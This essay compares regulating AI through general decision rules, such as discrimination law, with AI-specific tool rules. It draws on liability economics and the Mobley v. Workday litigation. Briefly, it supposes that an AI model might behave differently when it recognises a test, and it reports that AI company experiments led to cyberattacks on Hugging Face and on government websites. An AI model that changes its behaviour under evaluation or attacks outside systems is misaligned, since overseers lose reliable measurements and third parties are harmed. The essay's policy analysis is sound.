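# Regulating the decision rather than the tool: when laws written for human decision-makers can govern AI

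## Rules for decisions and rules for tools

Governments can regulate artificial intelligence (AI) in two broad ways. They can apply general laws, such as those against discrimination, fraud and market manipulation, which forbid certain decisions, acts or results no matter who or what produces them. Or they can write laws about AI itself, with duties for the people who build, sell or use it. Legislators have recently been active in the second approach. US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Critics of this lawmaking argue that the older, general laws already cover most of what people fear from AI.

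Suppose a woman applies for a job as a payroll clerk. The employer runs every application through screening software bought from a vendor. The software gives hers a low score, and she gets a rejection email without any recruiter having opened her CV.

In the United States she could bring much the same claim as an applicant could have in 1975. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A court would ask whether the employer rejected her because of her sex or, failing that, whether its screening method passes women at a markedly lower rate than men without a business justification. It would ask the same questions if a recruiter had done the screening instead of a program. Title VII is a *decision rule*, meaning that it applies to a decision or act, or to its result, whether a person or a machine produced it.

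New York City's law on hiring software, by contrast, is a *tool rule*, a rule whose duties begin when someone builds, sells or uses a certain technology. Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, summarises it as a ban on using AI tools to aid hiring decisions unless the employer carries out annual bias audits. An employer that uses the software must do the audits even if every rejection was fair, but would not have to if a prejudiced recruiter read the CVs instead.

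An *entity rule* applies to someone because of the kind of organisation they run. For example, a statute might require every very large AI developer to follow a safety plan, which is close to what *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes. If the screening software used such a developer's model, the developer's duties would concern how it runs its laboratory and would be of little use to the payroll clerk.

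The two kinds of rules can apply at the same time. A New York employer must both have the audit done and comply with Title VII, and a clean audit does not by itself defeat a discrimination claim.

### Results, acts and timing

An *outcome rule* is a decision rule that someone breaks by producing a certain result, however it came about. The standard example is the US doctrine of disparate impact. A neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group is unlawful unless the employer can justify it, and nobody has to prove intent. *The Next Frontier in AI Regulation Is Procedure* (Arnold and Musser, 2023) describes the federal enforcement agency's rule of thumb that a success rate below 80 per cent of another group's counts as presumptive evidence of discrimination. One can compare the rates without knowing how the selector works, which is a large part of the appeal of outcome rules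 when the selector is a neural network.

An *action rule* prohibits a specific act. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, for example, makes it a crime to intentionally enter a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it, even if no damage follows. Action rules often contain a word like "intentionally", which is hard to apply to an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one.

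Rules also differ in timing. *Before-the-fact* rules require precautions before anything happens, and *after-the-fact* rules impose liability once harm has occurred. Most decision rules apply after the fact and most tool rules before it, but there are exceptions. A law requiring every lender to test its scoring method for unequal results before using it, whether loan officers or a model did the scoring, would be a before-the-fact decision rule. Automatic liability for any damage that an AI system causes would be an after-the-fact tool rule. Colorado's AI Act, as the legislature passed it in May 2024, combined before-the-fact and after-the-fact rules. It required "reasonable care" against discrimination by high-risk systems, together with risk management programmes and impact assessments. As Lyons complains, a company that did all the paperwork gained only a presumption of reasonable care,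 which an opponent could still rebut.

A popular argument against regulating AI by its capabilities is about timing. Stoica (2026) makes it through the analogy in his title, *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, and favours continuous evaluation of AI in real-world use. The analogy is sound for prisons but less so for law in general, since states require surgeons, pilots and lorry drivers to qualify before they can work.

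### Regulating use and regulating conduct

A law on the use of AI in hiring is still a rule about a tool, because it places no duties on an employer who never uses AI. A ban on discriminatory hiring applies whether the discrimination comes from software or from a person's prejudice. Much public debate overlooks this difference when it contrasts regulating a technology with regulating its use and treats regulation of use as the neutral, light-handed option.

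Dean Ball's 2024 post *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, is an early source for the distinction between rules for decisions and rules for tools. Ball later advised the White House on AI policy and is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). His post separates three approaches. Model-level regulation means formal oversight and approval of the most capable AI models. Use-level regulation means a rule for each anticipated use, such as in classrooms, police departments or insurance companies. Conduct-level regulation, which he favours, relies on existing law that is largely technology-neutral, and amends it where it is too burdensome or misses a new crime. Of the three, only conduct-level regulation consists of rules for decisions, because the other two start from the tool.

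Ball's example came from the launch of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that could talk and see. During the demonstration, a researcher pointed his phone's camera at his face and asked the model to guess his emotional state, which it did. The European Union's AI Act prohibits the use of AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Ball finds it senseless that a teacher can legally look at a pupil's face and conclude that he is upset, but might be breaking the law by asking ChatGPT the same thing.

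The example separates use from conduct well. It is weaker as an argument that the prohibition is silly, because a camera can grade every employee's mood all day, which no manager can do, and a legislature might reasonably object only to the camera.

Ball was answering Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who had written that regulation based on use or risk often ends up far broader than regulation of a specific technology. Hammond apparently replied beneath the post, agreeing that conduct-based law would be better than the European approach but adding that it is even broader, and that none of this affects the case for singling out a few frontier laboratories by the computing power they use. That seems right, because decision rules spare AI developers a special regime by applying to everybody.

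Confusing use with conduct can also lead readers to misinterpret the statistics. Truth on the Market's *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble?*, a survey of US state AI bills, found that roughly three-quarters of the bills it examined focus on downstream uses rather than on the design or development of models. The survey is mainly about preemption, the power of Congress to displace state law, and it concludes that a federal statute confined to model development would leave most state AI laws standing in some form. However, its "use layer" covers both how organisations deploy AI systems and the conduct those systems enable. A bill requiring audits of hiring software would count towards the three-quarters even though it is a tool rule, so the figure does not show how many of the bills are decision rules.

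The survey cautions that a law's label can be a poor guide to its effect. Suppose a state passes a statute against fraud that makes the developers of AI models jointly and severally liable, so that a victim can recover the whole loss from the developer even though somebody else committed the fraud. In practice, the statute forces developers to change how they build their models, and the survey classes its effect with direct regulation of models, even though the statute may read like a rule about conduct.

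### The EU AI Act as a tool rule

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the most elaborate tool rule in the field. Apart from outright prohibitions and special provisions for general-purpose models, its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission describes two ways a system can become high-risk. First, it can qualify if it is a product covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I, as some medical software is, or a safety component of one. Second, it can qualify if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive areas including employment, education and credit. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task.

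According to the compliance firm Dastra, high-risk AI systems must meet requirements for risk management, data governance, technical documentation, human oversight, transparency, accuracy, and robustness. They must also undergo a conformity assessment, which checks them against these requirements.

On the European Commission's *Employment* page, software that ranks or scores candidates for a shortlist is high-risk, even where recruiters can override it. The filter exempts programs that schedule interviews and software that only sorts the information in CVs into a searchable database. A tool that the payroll clerk herself uses to tailor her CV to the vacancy is outside the category. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement alone does not change the classification, so employers could not avoid it just by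 adding a person at the end of the process.

This classification does not depend on fairness. A program that ranks applicants is high-risk even if it treats them all even-handedly. European discrimination law, not the Act, covers a bigoted recruiter who works on paper. The Act adds precautions that must be taken before any applicant has been wronged, and requires records that may later help an applicant who is.

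The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will apply later than first planned. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, moved the starting date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk through Annex I. According to its preamble, the burden was "heavier than expected" because of delays in preparing the technical standards that show providers how to comply and in setting up national governance and conformity assessment. If a vendor put a system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A European job applicant whom a private employer's existing software rejects this month can therefore rely on discrimination law but not yet on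 the Act's high-risk chapter, which may never apply to that software if the vendor leaves the design alone.

### Technology neutrality

The preference for decision rules rests on an older principle, *technology neutrality*, which holds that law should regulate the uses and effects of technology without naming or favouring a particular one. Emissions trading is a familiar example, since it puts a price on carbon and lets firms choose how to emit less. The EU wrote the principle into its telecommunications law in 2002 so that competing kinds of network would face the same obligations.

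Technology neutrality has a weak and a strong sense when applied to AI. In the weak sense, a law is neutral if it does not discriminate between AI techniques. The AI Act is largely neutral in this sense, because its definition of AI covers both machine learning and logic-based systems and it leaves technical solutions to standards. In the strong sense, a law is neutral if it treats decisions by machines and people alike, as Title VII does and the AI Act does not. People who praise neutrality in AI law often mean only one of these.

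The strong sense draws heavily on a debate about the early internet. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, Easterbrook (1996) recalled that a dean of the University of Chicago Law School had been proud to offer no course in "The Law of the Horse". Many cases deal with horse sales, horse racing or people kicked by horses, but lawyers understand them by learning contract and tort. A course on horse cases would miss the principles that connect them to the rest of the law. Easterbrook, a federal judge, thought a "law of cyberspace" would have the same flaw.

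Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, replied that people could learn something general from cyberspace. Behaviour there depends on software as well as on law, social norms and prices. Programmers can decide whether a site checks its visitors' ages and whether it protects their privacy. A government that looks only at individual conduct overlooks the design choices that make some conduct easy and other conduct impossible. People who want rules for how companies build AI can make the same argument today.

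Bert-Jaap Koops, a Dutch scholar of technology regulation, showed in 2006 that people used the principle for several distinct aims, including equal treatment of online and offline conduct and statutes that do not need constant revision. Brad Greenberg, writing on US copyright law in 2016, doubted that neutral wording copes well with technologies its drafters could not foresee. The AI Act's history supports both the principle and the doubts about it. The Commission's 2021 proposal was a tool rule that concentrated on specific uses, and it went out of date before it became law, when ChatGPT and its rivals arrived with no single use. Legislators had to add a more specific tool rule, with duties for general-purpose models and stricter ones for models presumed to pose systemic risk, a presumption that begins at 10^25 arithmetic operations in training.

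### The case for decision rules, and the doubts

The advocates' simplest argument is that the law should treat equal harms equally. Lyons, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that a candidate who loses a job because of his race suffers the same injury whether the cause was "a biased supervisor, a faulty spreadsheet, or a poorly designed algorithm". If only the algorithm carries extra legal risk, some employers will keep relying on the supervisor, and Lyons thinks a well-calibrated system may often be less biased. He prefers Utah's approach, under which using AI is no defence to a breach of consumer protection law. The same statute also requires businesses to disclose generative AI in dealings with consumers, which is a mild tool rule, so even committed advocates seem to want a few such rules.

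A further argument, made by Perault (2025) in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, is that large companies can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to comply with a complicated regime for building models, but start-ups cannot. He writes for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in such start-ups, which is a reason to check his argument rather than dismiss it. Although his title refers to "use", he mostly defends conduct law. He writes that "there are no exceptions in the law for AI" and notes that the state punishes an attack with a hammer without regulating how manufacturers make hammers. He concedes that prosecutors may need technical training and that agencies may need money to enforce existing law.

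Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that legislators cannot gather the scattered, fast-changing knowledge needed to write good rules for a new technology. Dickinson also expects the companies with the most at stake to shape whatever rules emerge, and agencies to find those rules too cumbersome to update. Courts make smaller mistakes, in Dickinson's view, by applying general principles of tort, contract and criminal law. Dickinson accepts some new law but wants it to be "rare, modest, and general".

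The comparison between AI and a hammer is weak because companies that build AI agents have had to ask what the agents will do next, which nobody has to ask about a hammer. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) recounts how badly designed experiments at AI companies led to cyberattacks in the summer of 2026 on the AI company Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The companies had not released the models involved, so a law about deploying AI would not have applied. The law against computer intrusion covers such attacks only if they are intentional, and it is far from clear that anyone intended these. MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee how companies develop and test AI.

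Incidents of this sort led Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI’s Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, to argue instead for limiting AI's use and consequences through legislation and company self-monitoring. They consider it pointless to demand guarantees from the technology, since nobody can guarantee how current AI systems will behave. Their premise is persuasive, but it does not show that precautions during testing are pointless, because a laboratory that cannot predict its model's behavior can still cut the model off from the internet.

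### The parts of a decision rule

A rule needs more than the right subject matter to have any effect, but the claim that "existing law already covers it" is usually about subject matter. The table breaks an outcome rule and an action rule, both from US federal law, into their parts.

| Part | Disparate impact in hiring | Computer intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Employers, employment agencies, unions | Anyone |
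| Forbidden act or result | A selection practice with unequal results that the employer cannot justify | Entering a computer without authorisation and obtaining information |
| Mental element | None | Intention |
| Proof | Statistics on who passed; the employer must then show business necessity | Evidence of the entry, the missing authorisation and the intention |
| Sanction | Court orders, back pay | Fines, imprisonment, sometimes damages |

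The addressee of a rule is whoever must obey it. When a recruiter decides, that is obviously the employer. But if the employer bought software from a vendor, who may have built it on another developer's model, the company that must answer for a rejection may have little idea why the software made it. That is why *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a rejected applicant sued a vendor of screening software, has drawn so much attention.

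The act or result that a rule forbids has to fit what the machine does. An outcome rule needs a result that someone can measure, and an action rule covers only the acts its drafters described. The *mental element* is the intention, knowledge or carelessness that a claimant or prosecutor must prove before an act counts as a breach. Courts look for it in people and companies, so if a rule requires intention and only a program could have had it, the claim may fail even when no one disputes the harm.

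A good claim can fail for lack of proof. The payroll clerk does not know her own score, let alone the other applicants' scores. In a much older example from Arnold and Musser, a passenger hurt in a stagecoach crash could in theory sue the driver, but few did, because until the mid-nineteenth century the law of evidence barred anyone with an interest in the outcome from testifying, including the victim. Software may eventually make proof easier, since an investigator can rerun a screening program on altered CVs but cannot do that with a recruiter. This will help only if somebody has the right to demand access to the program.

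A sanction's effect depends on who can seek it and how long that takes. A regulator working alone will not catch much, and Congress has several times let private citizens sue too, over polluted air and water in the 1970s and over junk faxes and automated calls in 1991. It can also take years to establish that an old power covers a new problem. The Federal Trade Commission first treated careless data security as an "unfair or deceptive" practice in 2002, relying on statutory words from 1938. According to Arnold and Musser, no court explicitly held that the commission had that power until 2015.

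## When liability for outcomes makes people careful

A sanction can protect people who never go to court, because a firm that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. Economists call this deterrence, and much of the case for governing AI through after-the-fact decision rules depends on it. If the threat of a discrimination suit makes an employer test its screening software, legislators have less need to require testing.

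In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Steven Shavell (1984), an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out when the threat of liability is enough. He compared liability with regulation on four points: whether firms or the authorities know more about a risk, whether a firm could pay for the harm it might do, whether it might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that societies had been broadly sensible to leave ordinary accidents mainly to liability and to regulate many hazards to health and the environment. The harms people fear from AI include some of both kinds.

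### The care model

The reasoning is easiest to follow in the model from Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. A firm can spend money on precautions. Let x be the amount it spends, q(x) the probability that it causes harm, which falls as x rises, and h the size of the harm in money. Society bears the cost of the precautions as well as the expected harm, so the best level of care is the one that minimises

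x + q(x)h

The firm considers only what it expects to pay. Let p be the chance that a court makes it pay once it has caused harm, and w the most it is able to pay. The firm then minimises

x + q(x) · p · min(h, w)

where min(h, w) means the smaller of h and w. The two expressions are identical if p is 1 and h is no more than w. In any other case the firm's expected bill is too low, and it tends to take too little care.

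Suppose a company's AI system has a 50 per cent chance of causing $10 million of harm, and $3 million of extra testing would remove the risk. The testing would save society $5 million in expected harm, so it is worth doing. A company that was certain to pay for any harm it caused would do it. But if the company had only a one in four chance of having to pay when it caused harm, testing would save it an expected $1.25 million, so it would not spend the $3 million. It would do the testing only if that chance were above 60 per cent.

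The model requires a money value for every harm, which is easier to set for a wrecked car than for a job refused because of race. It also assumes that firms weigh financial costs and benefits. Even so, it shows that a law can prohibit exactly the conduct it should and still leave a well-run company with no financial reason to comply.

In the version above, the firm pays for harm however careful it was, which lawyers call strict liability. Under the more common negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the courts require. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, explains that both rules can produce the best level of care. To apply strict liability, a court needs to observe only the harm, but to apply negligence it must also find out what the firm did and work out what it should have done. Needing less information is a considerable advantage of strict liability where experts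 disagree about how much testing a neural network needs.

A negligence rule also gives a careful firm no reason to do less of a risky activity. If employers were liable only for careless screening, an employer with a carefully tested but imperfect program would owe nothing whether it screened 1,000 people or 100,000, even though screening more people would cause more wrongful rejections. Shavell notes that the same problem arises with anything courts find hard to include in the standard of care, such as research and development. A developer that meets the expected standard of testing may therefore have little legal incentive to look for better methods.

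### Who knows about the risk

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the firm, so it works best when the firm understands the danger better than an official could. Shavell gave the example in 1983 of a man who chops down a tree in his back garden and hits his neighbour's garage. No public authority could know much about that tree. A regulator who cannot tell firms apart has to set one standard for all of them, which will be too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous. For other hazards, officials know enough to set the standard themselves. The right way to pasteurise milk is easy to find out, and a public agency may understand the cancer risk of a chemical better than the factory that uses it.

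With AI, this knowledge is split up. An employer knows what the job involves, the vendor knows how the program scores CVs, and the developer of the underlying model has seen how it behaves in tests. Each probably knows more about its own part than a regulator does, which favours liability. But a firm can guard only against dangers it recognises. In the summer of 2026, companies ran badly designed experiments that led to cyberattacks, even though they surely knew more about their unreleased models than any official did.

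Shavell also considered a regulator who knows something about the risk that firms do not. Firms that underestimate a danger will take too little care even if they are certain to pay for the harm, and a required standard can correct this. A public body that tests models from several companies might have such knowledge, since it could notice a problem that each company had dismissed as a quirk of its own system.

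### Who can pay, and who gets sued

A firm has no financial reason to worry about the part of a harm that exceeds its assets. If the company in the example had only $2 million, its expected bill would be $1 million at most, and it would skip the testing even if every victim were certain to win in court. AI probably makes this problem more common, because a small company can now rent a powerful model and use it on many people. A catastrophe could cost more than even the largest developer owns.

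Insured firms still have a reason to be careful if their insurer can observe how careful they are and charge careless firms higher premiums. If the insurer cannot observe this, full cover would remove the incentive to be careful, so according to Shavell's 2008 account firms typically buy only partial cover and still take less than ideal care. For AI, the effect of insurance on care depends largely on whether insurers can learn to distinguish well-tested systems from those that are only marketed well.

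A firm may also escape liability because nobody sues. Shavell's examples are mostly environmental: a cancer with several possible causes, an illness that appears decades later, or damage spread so thinly that no victim would find it worthwhile to sue. The payroll clerk from the hiring example faces a similar difficulty because she doesn't know why she was rejected.

AI could make such cases easier or harder to prove. Software can record every application, its score and the version of the program that produced the score, whereas recruiters forget their reasons or later give ones that are easier to defend. The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically. But a company that fears lawsuits has a motive to keep only the logs the law requires.

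Opacity lowers p where a claimant has to explain a single decision, since even the vendor may not know why a neural network gave one CV a low score. It matters less under an outcome rule such as disparate impact, where a claimant can start by comparing the pass rates of whole groups. Anonymous AI agents are a more serious threat to liability. If someone launches an agent that opens accounts under invented names and defrauds people, the victims may be unable to identify anyone to sue, even with excellent evidence of the fraud.

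Market pressure does not substitute for liability in hiring. Customers who know that a product is dangerous will pay less for it, so the manufacturer has some reason to be careful even without liability. But employers buy screening software, while applicants bear the consequences of its mistakes. The vendor loses no sale when its software wrongly rejects an applicant, unless the employer notices or has to pay.

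### What it costs to use the law

Lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. If compensation were the only aim, insurance would be cheaper, so the case for liability rests largely on deterrence.

Liability costs money only after harm has occurred, whereas inspectors need salaries whether or not anything goes wrong. If the threat of a suit leads every firm to take a precaution that prevents the harm completely, there will be no suits to pay for.

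That threat fails when suing costs more than the victim could win. Suppose that a faulty program costs an applicant $10,000 in wages, that a lawsuit would cost her $20,000, and that the employer could have prevented the error for $100. She will not sue, and an employer who knows this will not spend the $100. AI may lower the cost of suing by doing some of a lawyer's work, but a dispute about a model's inner workings may require expensive experts.

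In 1977 the economist Donald Wittman described the choice between regulation and liability as one between monitoring inputs, such as a driver's speed, and monitoring outputs, such as collisions. Regulation becomes more attractive when checking precautions costs less than finding injuries and establishing who caused them.

Some precautions taken with AI are easy to count but hard to judge. An inspector can confirm that a vendor ran 5,000 tests without knowing whether they were the right ones. Outcomes vary more in how easy they are to measure. Pass rates for men and women are easy to calculate if the employer has kept the data, but it could take years to trace small financial losses among a chatbot's users to its bad advice. For the same AI system, an outcome rule may therefore suit one kind of harm and required precautions another.

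### Multiplying the damages

If a company that causes harm has only a probability p of being held liable, courts can in theory make up for this by multiplying damages by 1/p. In the testing example, p is one in four, so the court would set damages at four times the harm, or $40 million. Without the testing, the company then faces a 50 per cent chance of causing harm and, if it does, a 25 per cent chance of paying $40 million. Its expected damages are $5 million, equal to the expected harm to society, so it buys the testing.

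However, the company must be able to pay the multiplied sum. If it has less than $24 million, its expected bill falls below $3 million and it will again skip the testing, even if it could have paid for the $10 million harm. A multiplier thus corrects for the chance of escaping suit but makes the problem of limited assets worse. It also doesn't help when an AI agent is anonymous and nobody can ever find its owner.

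Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award damages that exceed the harm only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. On this view, a vendor that hides a known bias in its software should pay a multiple of the harm, while the owner of a delivery robot that hits a parked car in broad daylight should pay only for the damage to the car. Polinsky and Shavell point out that American law instead considers how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was and how wealthy the defendant is.

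In *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging*, a 2003 case about bedbugs in a motel, a jury awarded each guest $5,000 in compensation and $186,000 in punitive damages. The total was about 38 times the harm, which the formula would justify if the motel could expect to pay in only one case out of 38. Multiples of that size are unusual, because the US Supreme Court said earlier that year that few punitive awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages* (Sharkey, 2013) finds that the court has almost entirely rejected deterrence as the purpose of punitive damages in favour of retribution, although states keep some freedom to pursue deterrence under their own law.

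Employers who lose disparate impact cases under Title VII do not owe punitive damages, so awards include nothing extra to account for applicants who never discovered the discrimination. This weakens the best-known outcome rule as a way to get employers to check their software.

Multiplying damages also requires a court to estimate p, which is difficult because many cases stay hidden. If a court quadruples damages but the company had an even chance of paying, the expected bill in the example rises to $10 million. The company would then spend $8 million to avoid a $5 million loss to society.

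A tax could fill the gap instead. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, proposes using liability to the full and adding a tax only for the harm that escapes suit. In the example, the tax on the untested system would be $3.75 million, which added to the $1.25 million of expected liability equals the full expected harm of $5 million. But the state would have to estimate the expected harm in advance to set the tax, and nobody can do that with much confidence for a new AI system.

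### Liability on top of a minimum standard

In Shavell's 1983 model, using lawsuits and regulation together is usually better than using either alone, though the public argument about AI often treats them as alternatives. He illustrates this with firms that could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Each firm knows how much harm it could cause, but the regulator knows only the range. On his assumptions, the least dangerous firm should spend about $69 on care and the most dangerous about $92. With regulation alone, the regulator would require every firm to spend $86.12, the right amount for the average firm. The table gives the results for three combinations of a firm's assets and its chance of being sued.

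| Each firm's assets | Chance of suit after harm | Better if used alone | Best required spending if combined with liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

With the strongest liability, the $70 minimum affects only firms that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm. The others spend more than that anyway, because they expect to pay if something goes wrong. With the weakest liability, every firm spends exactly what the regulator requires, and the prospect of a suit doesn't increase that spending.

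The dollar figures are invented, so a legislature cannot use them to decide how strict an AI law should be, but the logic behind them is useful. When liability works tolerably well, the law can set a low minimum, because firms that know their systems are dangerous will do more than it requires. The weaker liability is, the more precautions the law has to require.

*In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation* challenges the consensus that rules applied after harm has happened are better because governments know more by then. It accepts that this information is useful when firms differ, but argues that waiting can be prohibitively costly, especially when firms with limited liability cause the harm. This objection is strongest for AI companies with few assets and weakest for a large employer whose hiring results are easy to check.

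### When results are hard to measure

Regulators can also set a standard for results without waiting for anyone to suffer harm. Performance-based regulation specifies a result and lets firms decide how to achieve it. A regulator might, for example, limit the pollution from a car without prescribing the engine. This approach resembles an outcome rule, and it appeals to people who want AI law to be neutral about technology.

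Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has long warned against too much enthusiasm for performance-based regulation. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), he does not reject the approach but denies that it is a panacea, and he urges regulators to examine closely how they will enforce a standard and what unintended consequences it may have.

Volkswagen, for example, programmed its diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and to run their pollution controls fully only then, so on the road they emitted many times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Coglianese (2015), in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, concluded that a regulator gets the result it measures, which may not be the one it wanted. Similarly, a vendor could tune an AI hiring program to do well on the sample of CVs that an auditor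 uses, and an AI model might behave differently if it recognised a test, even if nobody had programmed it to.

Some outcomes are too rare to measure. A nuclear power plant that has never had a serious accident may be safe or merely lucky, and regulators cannot wait for an accident to find out which. They can likewise learn little from the good record of an AI system that might fail disastrously once in ten years. Other outcomes are never observed. An employer can see how the people it hired perform, but not how well the applicants its software rejected would have performed.

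The measurement also has to come in time. In the early 1990s New Zealand replaced detailed building rules with a performance-based code, which gave builders more freedom over how to keep water out. Thousands of homes leaked and rotted, but the damage took years to appear, and by then many of the companies responsible had closed. AI can shorten the wait, because a program that screens thousands of people soon produces enough data to compare groups, and its owner can test it on old applications before using it on new ones. But AI can also cause harm faster, which is one reason financial regulators require automatic limits on electronic trading.

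### Rules about how a firm manages risk

If the result is hard to measure and the right precautions differ from firm to firm, a regulator can require each firm to make a plan. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer study rules that direct organisations to plan for a public goal but leave them flexibility in how they reach it. They contrast these with performance-based rules, which fix the result, and technology-based rules, which fix the equipment or method. From case studies in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection, they conclude that management-based rules can work well when firms vary and their results are hard to monitor.

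Under food safety rules, for example, a meat processor has to identify the points where contamination could occur, choose a control for each, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and keep records showing that the controls work. An inspector can act before anyone gets sick, and the legislature can write the law without knowing each plant's layout.

Much AI law follows this pattern, including the risk management duties in the EU AI Act. It suits a technology that varies so much between uses, but it shifts the burden to inspectors, who must tell a serious plan from one that is only well written. A vendor might document hundreds of risks and never change its software. AI also makes such documents very easy to produce, so their length and polish are now even weaker evidence of care.

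A management-based rule can be a decision rule rather than a tool rule. For example, a law could make every lender test its scoring method for unequal results, and the lender would still face liability if the results were unlawful. Shavell observes that compliance with regulation does not generally protect a firm from liability. His model supports that principle, because if filing a plan made a firm safe from suit, the firm would have no financial reason to do more than the plan required. By the same logic, the rebuttable presumption that Lyons disliked was one of the more sensible parts of Colorado's original AI Act.

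## Who answers when several companies share a decision

The threat of a lawsuit makes a company careful only if it expects to pay. When several companies contribute to a decision, each may expect another to pay. Suppose the software that rejected the payroll clerk runs on a language model. A developer built the model, a vendor turned it into a screening product, and the employer deployed it. The user, a recruiter, opened the ranked list and invited the top twenty people to interview.

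The developer, the vendor, the employer and the recruiter can each say that somebody else decided, and the reasons they give may all be true. The developer says it sold a general-purpose model and did not know that anyone would use it to rank clerks. The vendor says it supplies scores and leaves hiring to its customers. The employer says it bought a reputable product whose formula the vendor keeps secret, and the recruiter says they never saw the clerk's application because it was on page nine of the list.

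The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in 1980. He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. He asked what each official had done and known, rather than blaming whoever was at the top or the whole group. A court can make one company answer to the victim without examining every contributor this way, and leave the others to share the cost under their contracts.

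The law can also hold the wrong person responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the operator similarly absorbs blame that would otherwise fall on the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the crew of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected. The recruiter would be in a similar position if the employer disciplined her for trusting a ranking she could not check.

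Title VII avoids much of this problem by regulating the employer, which cannot escape liability by handing its hiring to someone else. But the same faulty program may be rejecting people at hundreds of employers, and only the vendor can repair it. An applicant who sues one employer at a time may never get the program repaired.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. By his account, he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's recruitment software, and has been rejected every time. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the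 employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

The federal statutes Mobley relied on do not mention software vendors. They bind employers and employment agencies, and they define "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, then filed a brief supporting him. In July 2024, Lin's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) allowed part of the case to proceed.

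The judge in Mobley v. Workday rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency. Such agencies find workers for employers, but Mobley had found the vacancies himself and came across Workday's software only after deciding to apply.

She accepted that Workday could be the employers' *legal agent*, someone who acts on another's behalf and under their control. Earlier courts had held a company liable as an agent when an employer delegated a traditional employer function to it. Rejecting applicants is such a function, and Lin found nothing in the statutes to suggest that delegating it to software is different from delegating it to people. She wrote that distinguishing between the two would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

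Her ruling does not cover every vendor. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and deletes everyone over forty, the company that made the spreadsheet program is not the employer's legal agent, because the program took no part in choosing whom to hire. The same is true of the company whose email service delivers the rejections. By contrast, Mobley described Workday's tools as recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

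Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical case in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it do not know this. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer could not be sued for intentional discrimination unless it knew what was happening. If the vendor could not be sued either, nobody would be liable. Workday wanted to leave the matter to the legislature, but Lin saw "no need to wait for a legislative fix", since Congress had already included the word "agent" in the statutes.

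The judge dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because a company's knowledge that its product disadvantages a group is not enough to show intent. The case has continued on the disparate impact claim.

In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which people must opt in to join. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) is only a first step that lets potential members be told about the case. Members must be 40 or over and have applied through Workday since September 2020. Workday's AI must also have scored, sorted, ranked or screened them without recommending them, and the result must have reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection. The collective excludes people whom the software filtered only by the employer's own criteria, for the same reason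 as in the spreadsheet example.

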